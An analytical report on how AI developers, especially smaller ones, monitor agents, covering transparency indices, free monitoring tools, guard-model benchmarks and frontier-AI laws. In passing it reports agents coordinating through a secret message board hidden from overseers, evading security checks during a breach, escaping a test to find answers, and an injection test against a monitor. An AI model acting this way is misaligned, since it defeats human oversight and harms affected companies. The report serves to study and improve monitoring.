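The top group, made up of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78 out of 100, the middle group 36 and the bottom group 15. The top group is not in the table because the Future of Life Institute did not grade its members. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, which puts Writer in the low 70s. Writer and AI21 Labs are much smaller than IBM, but both scored well ahead of Google, OpenAI and Meta, so a small company can clearly be open.

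IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon, which sell mainly to other businesses, had an especially large lead in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* on the resources used to build a model, such as training data and computing power. On those indicators they earned about five times as many points as the other companies. But this is weak evidence about their monitoring, because a company can describe its training data in detail without knowing what its agents are doing.

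*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers finished products instead of companies. It compiles public information on 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025. The developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four entries drew substantive comments. Ten agents provide detailed traces of their actions with a visible chain of thought, and six provide a summary of the reasoning without detailed traces. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. For many business agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether anyone can monitor individual runs. Four agents that act on their own have no documented way to stop them.

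The largest AI companies reported most thoroughly on safety. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had it in one category each. Across all 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries were empty. Business agents had the highest share of empty entries (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%).

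Even the smaller companies in these surveys are large by ordinary standards. The Agent Index included an agent only if its developer was worth at least $1 billion or belonged to certain industry groups, or if the agent was very popular. Nobody has surveyed firms like the hypothetical company with 200,000 sessions a month, so we don't know how many of them monitor anything.

### Counting safety staff

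Safety headcounts might show more than published plans do, but the large developers do not release them. For a Bloomberg Opinion column published by Mint, the London firm Glass.ai estimated that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so safety staff made up at most about 3.4%.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. It counted generously, including people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults. But it would have missed anyone whose public profile did not mention safety.

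OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low but declined to give their own figures. Anthropic objected that all its key teams do safety work, and that the count of 119 people "materially understates" the real number. The objection is reasonable, since an engineer who builds logging for the whole company may contribute more to monitoring than a safety researcher who never looks at a trace, but it is hard to check without the company's own figures. The estimate covers all safety work, so the number of people who review alarms must be much smaller.

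Figures for smaller developers are even scarcer. Z.ai, the Chinese company whose open-weight model Hugging Face used to investigate the July breach, told the Future of Life Institute in a questionnaire that its safety team had "10+" technical staff. They work on immediate product safety, such as building safety classifiers and preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions. The number isn't comparable with Glass.ai's, because Z.ai counted only technical staff in one team. OpenAI and Anthropic listed their safety teams in the same questionnaire but gave no headcounts.

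### Z.ai's account of its monitoring

Like Mistral and DeepSeek, Z.ai has published no safety framework or monitoring plan. But in its private answers to the questionnaire, it claimed to log all inputs and outputs when its models are used internally and to keep the records for at least 30 days. It also claimed to analyse all internal interactions for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world, and to edit or replace suspicious outputs automatically.

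Z.ai was just as thorough about emergencies. It reported that it had tested rolling a model back to an earlier version within 12 hours, had held a live drill in the past year, and had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. Keeping someone at a desk at all hours would occupy much of a team of just over ten people, so Z.ai presumably has people on call or borrows them from other teams.

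Z.ai mostly ticked options that the institute had written, so its answers do not show what its monitors look for, how much they miss or whether they have ever caught anything. The institute could not verify the answers. Z.ai may still monitor its internal work more completely than OpenAI did in June, when the ExploitGym tests had no chain-of-thought monitor.

All of this covers only what happens on Z.ai's own machines. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so Z.ai received no record of the work. If the model had deleted half the evidence, Z.ai would not have found out unless Hugging Face had told someone.

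### Who can see an open-weight model fail

Any compatible program can load an open-weight model's files, and the files contain nothing that sends reports to the developer. A developer could build reporting into its own software, but users can switch it off or use other software. Some users choose open-weight models because they do not want anyone else to see their data. More money does not help, because the developer lacks access to users' computers.

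The developer also can't withdraw a faulty model once other people have downloaded it. Z.ai's 12-hour rollback to an earlier version affects only its own service, and downloaded copies keep running until their owners replace them.

An open-weight developer therefore has to do more of its checking before release. OpenAI told the institute that it had trained gpt-oss, its open-weight model, on biological and hacking tasks to estimate how dangerous others could make it. It did not do this for GPT-5.5, and considered other tests sufficient for a model that people can use only through its platform. Such tests help with misuse that the developer can imagine, but they are a poor substitute for monitoring when nobody has predicted the failure.

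Other people can still see the failure, depending on where the model runs:

| Who | Closed model, run by its provider | Open-weight model, run by a hosting company | Open-weight model, run by its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Requests, answers, reasoning and internal states | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hosting company | Not involved | Requests, answers, reasoning and internal states | Not involved |
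| Downstream developer | Requests, answers, tool actions and often only a summary of the reasoning | Requests, answers, tool actions and usually the reasoning | Everything, including internal states |
| Anyone the agent affects | Whatever reaches their own systems | Whatever reaches their own systems | Whatever reaches their own systems |

The table shows what each party could record. Contracts and privacy law may stop it from keeping or reading the records.

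A large hosting company may be the best placed to notice rare failures of an open-weight model, because it can see many customers' traffic and might find a pattern in a fault that each customer encounters only once. But it has little reason to look, because it did not make the model, its customers may be paying for privacy, and monitoring would add to its costs without improving the service for most of them.

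If a model runs on its user's machine, there may be no outside company that can see it fail. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites an extreme case from June 2026, when University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. Neither the model's developer nor a hosting company would see anything, so the owners of the infected devices would have to notice the worm themselves. Matias and Zhang therefore argue that incident reporting should cover everyone involved in deploying a model, not only its developer.

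Open weights also make some kinds of detection easier. Anyone with suitable hardware can attach a probe to the model, repeat a suspicious session or study how the model behaves under pressure. DeepSeek has released checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, so outsiders can look for the point at which an unwanted behaviour appeared. With a closed model, only the provider can do any of this. Outsiders studying an open model still need to know which behaviour to look for, and they do not have the user traffic in which an unexpected one would first appear.

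### What a downstream developer can see

A downstream developer that uses a closed model knows what the model's answers led to, but only the provider can record the model's full reasoning and internal states.

Suppose a travel company's agent books a flight for the wrong passenger. The company can see the customer's request, the booking its own software made and the customer's complaint two days later. It may also get a summary of the model's reasoning, such as "I selected the passenger and completed the booking." The model may have noted in its full chain of thought that the name was missing and that it would reuse the one from the previous booking. The provider could read this, but it has no way of knowing that the name was wrong, so the session looks like a successful sale.

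A monitor at the travel company has to rely mainly on the agent's actions. This can work well if the company knows which actions are correct. For example, a few lines of code can compare the passenger's name with the name in the customer's request, at almost no cost and with few false alarms. Monitoring works much less well when the action is acceptable and only the reason for it is alarming, because the company's monitor doesn't have access to the full chain of thought.

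The provider has a different advantage, which is that it handles sessions from many companies. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of the 30 agents depend on model families from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If the model reuses old names at a thousand companies, its provider has the sessions from all of them, if it is allowed to keep them. But the provider needs someone to report a wrong booking before it can find the pattern. A downstream developer can make its report more useful by storing the provider's request number with each session, so that the provider can find the full record if it still exists.

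Many products involve another company between the model's developer and the customer. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets its customers build agents called Breeze Agents on OpenAI's models. OpenAI runs the model, HubSpot supplies the tools and templates, and the customer decides what starts the agent and whether a person has to approve its actions. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically can work without it. Staufer and colleagues note that the platform can't anticipate every use and that the business using it can't inspect the underlying model. If such an agent sends 500 customers the wrong invoice, each of the three companies might reasonably assume that another was monitoring the agent.

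Testing has the same gap. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the index's lead author criticises developers who rely on the safety of the underlying model and disclose little about the agent they built on it. A model that passed its provider's tests can fail once it has tools, memory and a customer database that those tests didn't include.

### What a lack of reports means

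A developer that reports no failures may have had none, may not have looked for them, or may have found some and not disclosed them. The lack of reports is more reassuring if the developer was likely to find failures and publish them.

Let *π* be an outsider's initial estimate of the chance that a developer's model caused a serious failure last year, and *q* the chance that the developer would have found and published such a failure. If the developer publishes nothing, the estimate should change to

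*π*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *πq*).

Here *q* is the share of the model's use that the developer monitors, multiplied by the share of failures its monitors catch and the chance that it publishes what it finds. The values below are invented. A closed developer that monitors 95% of use, catches 80% of failures and publishes 90% of what it catches would have a *q* of 0.68. If the initial estimate was 50%, it would fall to 24% when the developer reports no failure.

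An open-weight developer that is just as competent and honest, but has only 10% of its model's use on its own service, would have a *q* of 0.07, and its silence would lower the estimate from 50% to 48%. Silence from a closed developer that monitors well but publishes only one failure in ten would also lower it to 48%. An outsider could not tell from silence alone whether a developer was unable to see most failures or was hiding them.

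Other evidence could separate the explanations:

| Explanation for the silence | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No failure occurred | Heavy monitored traffic, a low measured miss rate and an outside search that also finds nothing |
| Nobody looked | No monitor or stored traces for the work in question; failures planted by an auditor raise no alarm |
| Someone found a failure and did not publish it | Internal incident records, accounts from staff, or notices to customers and regulators |

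Planted failures are probably the most useful of these. An auditor can run sessions in which an agent misbehaves on purpose, without warning the monitoring team, and count how many the team finds. This gives a rough miss rate and shows whether anyone responds to the alarms. It also works for a small developer that has never had a real incident. It can't show how well the team would detect failures the auditor didn't think of.

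Two of the explanations have applied to large developers. Until late July 2026, Anthropic had disclosed no breaches of real companies because it had not searched its records for them. OpenAI staff saw the agents' message board in late May, but the public learned of it only after the July breach. In June, an outsider would have been wrong to take either company's silence as a sign that nothing had gone wrong.

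The same caution applies to incident counts in the Agent Index. The University of Cambridge's announcement mentions published security incidents or concerns for five of the 30 agents, while a later version of the index lists eight. The difference may come from new incidents or from better information about old ones. Manus, which disclosed almost nothing about safety, is among the eight. Moonshot AI disclosed just as little and isn't among them, but its Kimi K3 model later got out of a test and found the answers on GitHub.

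Records kept by outsiders can fill part of the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents in the public AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. A developer that appears there often but never reports incidents itself is probably either not looking for them or not publishing what it finds. The total is a poor measure of how often AI fails, because it leaves out failures that nobody notices and also rises when more people use AI or report problems.

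### Money or priorities

xAI is one of the four major developers in Glass.ai's count, so a lack of money is an unlikely reason for its poor disclosure. It scored 14 out of 100 in the transparency index, level with Midjourney and far below AI21 Labs. The Future of Life Institute found no public monitoring plan and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It also counted no xAI publications on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks, compared with 46 from Anthropic. xAI did publish a risk framework with numerical thresholds in August 2025, but it did not answer the institute's latest questionnaire, although it had answered earlier ones.

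Declines over time are also informative, because a company that used to disclose something evidently had the means to. Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, about half its total, and Mistral's fell by 37, more than two-thirds. Some of this may be because Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators in 2025. Mistral also submitted no report that year, so the researchers compiled one from public information, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). But they also compiled Anthropic's report, and its score fell by only 5 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

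That conclusion is convincing for disclosure but only partly applies to monitoring. Publishing an existing plan takes a few days of someone's time. Building monitors and keeping someone available to respond to their alerts costs far more, and a small developer may be unable to afford it. A published plan also doesn't guarantee that the monitoring covers the right work. OpenAI's public description of its monitoring was among the most detailed the institute found, but when the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, OpenAI's agents had been using their secret message board for three weeks.

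## Free safety tools: ROOST and gpt-oss-safeguard

A small developer that can't afford to build its own monitors can download some of what it needs. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit, gives away software for detecting and reviewing harmful content. OpenAI has released two monitor models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone may use and modify. Free software mainly reduces the fixed cost of engineering, which burdens small firms most. However, most of these tools look for harmful content that people post or request, not for agents misbehaving on their own.

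### ROOST's money, tools and users

ROOST launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to its *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025), ROOST had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. That is just under $7 million a year, roughly the value of the computing used in OpenAI's investigation of the July breach. The founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations. Discord's chief legal officer chaired the board at the launch.

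ROOST offers two main programs. Osprey applies a company's rules to activity on its service in real time. Osprey's named users (Bluesky, Discord and Matrix) all run social or messaging services. Coop is a workspace for people who review flagged content. It sorts cases into queues, records decisions and sends reports of child sexual abuse material to the US clearinghouse that handles them.

Coop began as a startup's paid product called Cove. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) describes how the nonprofit bought the technology in July 2025, spent months rebuilding it so that organisations could run it themselves, and released version 1.0 in June 2026. One unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users told ROOST that Coop had cut its safety team's costs by about 95%.

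ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) reports that Kyodo, a messaging platform with a small team, pays $260 a month for the servers that run Coop, 60% less than the alternatives. Kyodo's six reviewers handled roughly 5,600 cases in one week. In its first two weeks with Coop, Kyodo found 19 threats to child safety that it would otherwise have missed. ROOST is describing its own product, but the case shows that a small team can run such a system. Software is also a small part of the cost. If the six reviewers worked full time at the $50 an hour assumed earlier, they would cost $52,000 a month, 200 times as much as the servers.

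### A written policy instead of training examples

To build an ordinary safety classifier, a developer collects thousands of examples, labels them according to a policy, and trains the classifier to distinguish those that violate the policy from those that don't. The classifier learns the policy only from these labeled examples, so when the policy changes, the developer has to produce new labels and train it further.

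gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy itself. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the developer supplies a written policy and the content to check, and the model returns a label and its reasoning. OpenAI first developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts. A developer can change the policy in the morning and use the new version in the afternoon.

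OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions, descriptions of what does and does not break the rules, and four to six short borderline examples. A policy for a travel company's agent might forbid bookings under a passenger name that does not come from the customer's current request. The examples would include a reused name that breaks the rule and one that is allowed because the customer confirmed it.

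Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle about 10,000. It can apply several policies at once, but each additional policy makes it slightly less accurate.

### How well it applies a policy

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how the models performed when given several policies at once. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI has not released.

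These scores understate how often the models are right on each policy, because an answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right label under every policy. OpenAI does not say how many policies there were. If there were ten and the errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean the model was right 92.6% of the time on each policy. GPT-5's score would mean it was right 92.0% of the time, so the free model's lead is small. On ToxicChat, a public collection of user requests to a chatbot, GPT-5 did slightly better than both free models.

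Outside researchers found larger weaknesses. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which rules of a policy each one had broken. In the easiest policies, the rules were independent. Harder policies added exceptions and conditions, so one rule could cancel or tighten another. The hardest also used invented terms, so models could not rely on what they already knew about safety rules. The table gives the share of cases in which a model named exactly the right set of broken rules.

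| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Kimi K2.6, whole policy | 50.4% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
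| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

The free models can apparently apply many of the rules individually but not work out how they interact. When Zhang and colleagues gave the larger model one rule at a time, it did better on exceptions and conditions than GPT-5.5 did with the whole policy. But they had already matched each rule with the relevant context, which a developer would have to do itself. The policies with exceptions averaged 29 rules, so checking one rule at a time means running the model about 29 times per conversation. The conversations were also short, and even with the longest policies, each case averaged 4,300 tokens, while the small company's traces run to 30,000.

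*SafePro* (2026) tested the smaller model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, on instructions to agents doing professional work, such as a request to email a customer for her full social security number and bank details. It detected 50.5% of the unsafe instructions. Qwen3Guard, a free model with fixed categories, detected only 10.9%, so a written policy helped. But three general models that received definitions of the unsafe categories detected between 88% and 92%. One of them was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose cheaper successor could read all of the small company's traces for $600 a month. The company may therefore get a better monitor by paying for one, unless it needs to keep its data on its own machines.

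Newer guard models may narrow the gap. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a model that judges a text against each numbered policy independently. Training on the right material also matters. In *BraveGuard* (2026), guard models used as released averaged 38.79% accuracy in one setting when judging sessions of computer-using agents, while models trained further on such sessions reached 82.38%. A developer that downloads a guard model made for chat can therefore expect it to do much worse on agents.

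### What a free download still costs

The larger model has 117 billion parameters and needs a chip with 80 GB of memory, according to OpenAI. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour, the chip costs about $1,800 a month, three times the cost of having Haiku 5.5 read every trace once. The chip would also have to process about 2,300 tokens per second on average, and the company would need to test whether it can. Many gaming computers have a chip large enough for the smaller model, which has 21 billion parameters and, TechInformed reports, fits on a chip with 16 GB of memory.

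The model also has to read the policy each time it runs. If the company checks each of its 8 million monthly messages separately, a 500-token policy adds 4 billion tokens a month to the 6 billion in the messages, unless the software can reuse its earlier processing of the policy.

This kind of monitoring has also used a lot of computing power at OpenAI, where safety reasoning has taken up as much as 16% of the total in some launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning, the reasoning adds 19% to the computing power used for other work (16/84). OpenAI later gave a similar figure, 20%, for monitoring its agents, but the 19% is a maximum and covers different work, so the match may be a coincidence. OpenAI often begins a launch with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

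To save computing power, OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner checks. A developer that copies this design needs similar classifiers, and may need labelled examples to train them. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so the free model is most useful to developers who don't have those examples.

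Delay is a bigger problem for agents than for chat. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if the tool detects something unsafe. That may be soon enough to remove a message, but by then an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

Someone also has to write the policies, test them and keep them current. OpenAI has published a free set for teenagers' safety, covering topics such as dangerous challenges and violent role play. A company whose agent issues refunds will have to write its own, and it needs labelled sessions to test whether they work. The guide advises against words like "generally" and "usually", which can cause confusion and false alarms. Without them, the policy writer has to decide what the agent may do in each exceptional case, which is harder than it sounds.

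The model's explanations can help with this, but OpenAI warns that its reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. A reviewer therefore has to check an explanation against the trace before changing a rule because of it.

The trace can also contain text written to influence the monitor. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user message was written to make the model say "access granted" although the system message forbade it. The smaller model resisted 51% of the time and the larger one 73%, both less often than the models OpenAI had built them from. In monitoring, the policy goes in the system message and the trace in the user message, so an instruction planted in a trace would reach the model the same way. These were chat tests, and the rate may differ when the model labels content, but a developer should try such instructions on its own monitor before relying on it.

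OpenAI does not help fix installations on other people's machines and sends users to community forums, which can work well. Kyodo struggled to install Coop because the documentation was incomplete, and volunteers helped it fix errors and reduce storage. Kyodo's chief executive described raising one problem and seeing it fixed within two days, but a company with an urgent failure at night can't count on volunteers to respond in time.

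### Rules for failures that nobody expected

A monitor that applies a written policy finds what the policy describes. Before May 2026, OpenAI might have written a rule against unauthorised internet access, and a good monitor could have used it to flag the agents that reached the internet. But OpenAI would have had little reason to write a rule against leaving notes for other agents in a software package service.

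A broader rule, such as flagging any action that the task did not require, could cover more failures. But the monitor would then have to work out what each task requires, including its exceptions, and gpt-oss-safeguard did very badly at this kind of reasoning in *SafePyramid*. Agents also take many unnecessary but harmless steps, so such a rule would probably raise many false alarms.

Guard models can also miss failures to act. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that they mostly check whether an agent is doing something forbidden. If a travel agent's AI cancels a flight at the airline's request and never tells the passenger, that check would miss the failure because every action the AI took was allowed. A policy can also list duties, but someone has to think of them first.

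Written policies are much more useful after someone has noticed a new failure. A probe needs examples to learn from, and a small developer could take years to collect them if the failure is rare. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer can describe the failure after seeing it once, make up a few examples for the policy and search its stored traces the same day. This may be the strongest reason for a small developer to keep a monitor that follows written policies ready, whether it is a free model or a cheap commercial one.

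Another approach is to learn rules from recorded failures. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes 15 guardrails learned from abnormal sessions of coding agents. In 300 test runs, the guardrails prevented some harmful actions, but in 55 of those runs the agent left unfinished some harmless work that it could have done. The approach needs a failure to learn from, so a person or program must still notice the first one.

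### Free tools for searching traces and probing models

Other free tools are better for finding that first failure because they let a developer ask broader questions. AISI's Inspect runs tests on models and agents and keeps detailed logs that people can examine. Transluce's Docent uses language models to search and group large collections of traces. A developer could ask it for sessions in which the agent worked around a restriction, without specifying the restriction or the method.

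The user still has to ask a useful question, and a language model has to read the traces. But the question can be much vaguer than a policy because it doesn't have to trigger an automatic response. If a search returns 50 unusual sessions and 45 are harmless, someone has spent an afternoon reviewing them, whereas a live monitor with the same error rate might have stopped 45 customers' work.

Developers can use Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, to look for failures before they happen in real use. One model plays the user and the tools, the model under test responds, and another model grades the result. This is useful for a developer with little traffic because it can create as many sessions as it can pay for. Suppose the small company simulates 1,000 sessions as long as its real ones, with Sonnet 5.5 in every role. The agent and the simulated user would cost about $250 each, and having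 the grader read the results once would cost $60. The company would spend about $560 in total for a chance to find failures that its customers might not trigger for years.

Petri's simulated sessions depend on the situations the developer describes and can't reproduce every detail of the real system. OpenAI's agents built their message board in a package service, and a simulation without that service would not have revealed the board. The model may also recognise that it is in a test. Petri can still help find general tendencies, such as whether an agent looks for a way around a restriction when a task seems impossible.

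A developer could use these tools to find new failures, then add a rule to its live monitor for each one. None of the tools stops an agent in a live product.

### Buying monitoring from a specialist

A developer that can't do this work itself can pay another company to do it. *The case for AGI safety products*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, announces that Apollo is building products to monitor and control AI coding agents, in addition to doing research. Apollo is leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The post argues that businesses will pay for monitoring because they need to understand how their agents fail, and that what a vendor learns from these customers will also help with more dangerous systems. The author admits that this is unproven.

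Unlike free software, a commercial service could spread fixed costs over many customers. For example, 100 customers could split the $36,000 monthly cost of round-the-clock cover, paying $360 each. The service could also compare failures across customers, as a large hosting company could.

To do this, it needs the customers' traces, which may contain personal data or trade secrets. Like a model's provider, it may also know too little about each product to recognise a mistake. Kyodo chose Coop partly to keep its data on its own systems.

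The post acknowledges that a vendor might gradually change its product if customers pay more for an analysis of how well their agents work than for a search for dangerous behaviour. The vendor might also focus on ordinary business errors because the market for frontier safety is too small. That focus could suit a small developer, whose agents are more likely to get an invoice wrong than to escape from a sandbox.

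Specialists make mistakes too. The post praises Irregular's evaluations, and Irregular later left tests connected to the internet by mistake.

### Dependence on the large developers

Large technology companies pay for many of the free tools, which creates a different problem with incentives. A small developer might rely on OpenAI for its agent, its monitor and the service that checks its images. If OpenAI raised a price or withdrew a tool, the developer would have little time to replace it.

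Developers are unlikely to lose access to software they can download. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a permanent shared resource that nobody can withdraw. The licence lets anyone keep using and modifying the model. OpenAI could stop improving it, though, and few small developers could afford to take over that work.

Online services are easier to withdraw. Kyodo's installation of Coop sends content to OpenAI's moderation service. OpenAI also offers a free classifier for child abuse images through Coop, but ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations must apply and get approval. Restricting such a tool is reasonable, and Coop's users have some choice because it also works with detection tools from Google and Meta. Customers of a paid vendor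 also depend on their vendor. Cove's customers relied on a startup whose technology changed hands in 2025.

Funders may have more influence through what they choose to build. ROOST began with child safety. In July 2026, the Montreal AI institute Mila announced an early version of a free model, made with ROOST, that stops chatbots from encouraging young people to kill themselves (Mila, 2026). According to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*, Roblox plans to contribute models that detect personal information, child endangerment and abusive voice chat. These models address serious harms, but none would alert a small developer that its agent had started leaving notes for other agents.

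## Laws that exempt smaller developers

Free tools only help developers that decide to look for failures. A law could require the others to look, but by late 2026 the main laws on advanced AI did not cover most smaller developers. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The four laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans, assess risks and report serious incidents, and none specifies a monitor that developers must use.

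### Where the four laws draw the line

California's *SB 53* (2025), the first of these laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains one. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has extra duties. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds.

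A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $170 million if a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, training uses 40% of that capacity, and the chip rents for $2.50 an hour. Under these assumptions, the run would take about 69 million chip hours.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, according to the compliance guide *EU AI Act*. Models above it fall under stricter rules for "systemic risk". These rules have no revenue test, so a small company that trained such a model would have the same basic duties as OpenAI. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is subject to the stricter EU rules but to none of the three state laws.

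| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations above | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Revenue above which extra duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | No revenue test |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Without undue delay |
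| Status in late 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; safety plans and audits from 2028 | Duties apply since August 2, 2025 |

Few models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The state laws would therefore cover more developers without being amended. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, so that they keep pace with frontier models. If it recommends a higher threshold and the legislature agrees, some of these developers would no longer be covered.

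The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended law instead uses revenue to decide who has the extra duties. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A start-up that has raised a lot of money but sold little could therefore spend $300 million on training and avoid the extra duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

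Developers can also stay below a compute threshold by counting selectively. For example, DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, but this left out the cost of training another model, R1, whose output it had used to improve V3 (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*). The state laws count the original training run and later changes to the model, but do not mention the training of such a "teacher" model.

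Casper and colleagues also want to let developers exclude computing used only to reduce risks to society. Otherwise, monitoring its training could push a developer over the threshold. If a training run took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and monitoring added 20%, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁶. The state laws probably avoid this problem, because monitoring is neither training nor a change to the model.

### Duties on each side of the line

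A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less has few duties under the state laws. For each new model, it must publish basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. It must report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger. But the penalty clauses for failing to report an incident apply only to large frontier developers, so they set no fine for smaller ones.

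A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework in the laws. The plan must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of internal risks. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the system, and Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028.

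California can fine these companies up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue.

In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow copyright law and summarise the training data. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, handle serious incidents and secure the models, even if the models are open-source.

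The EU provider can comply by following an approved code of practice or a European standard, or it can show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, according to *Article 55*, a guide to the provision. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

Most of the relief for small firms comes from the thresholds, but the laws include a few other measures. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic AI research. SB 53 calls for plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which could give researchers and smaller firms cheaper computing. The CalCompute provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the law does not reserve any of the computing for monitoring.

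### What counts as an incident

Many of the failures that came to light in 2026 would probably not count as critical safety incidents under the state laws, even at the largest developers. The laws list four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's trained parameters, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
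- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

The Hugging Face breach could plausibly be only the last kind. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, outside researchers found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to make models hack, not deceive OpenAI. But OpenAI could argue that the breach did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed a report,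 because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that had the same name as its fictional target. The state laws would probably not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive Anthropic.

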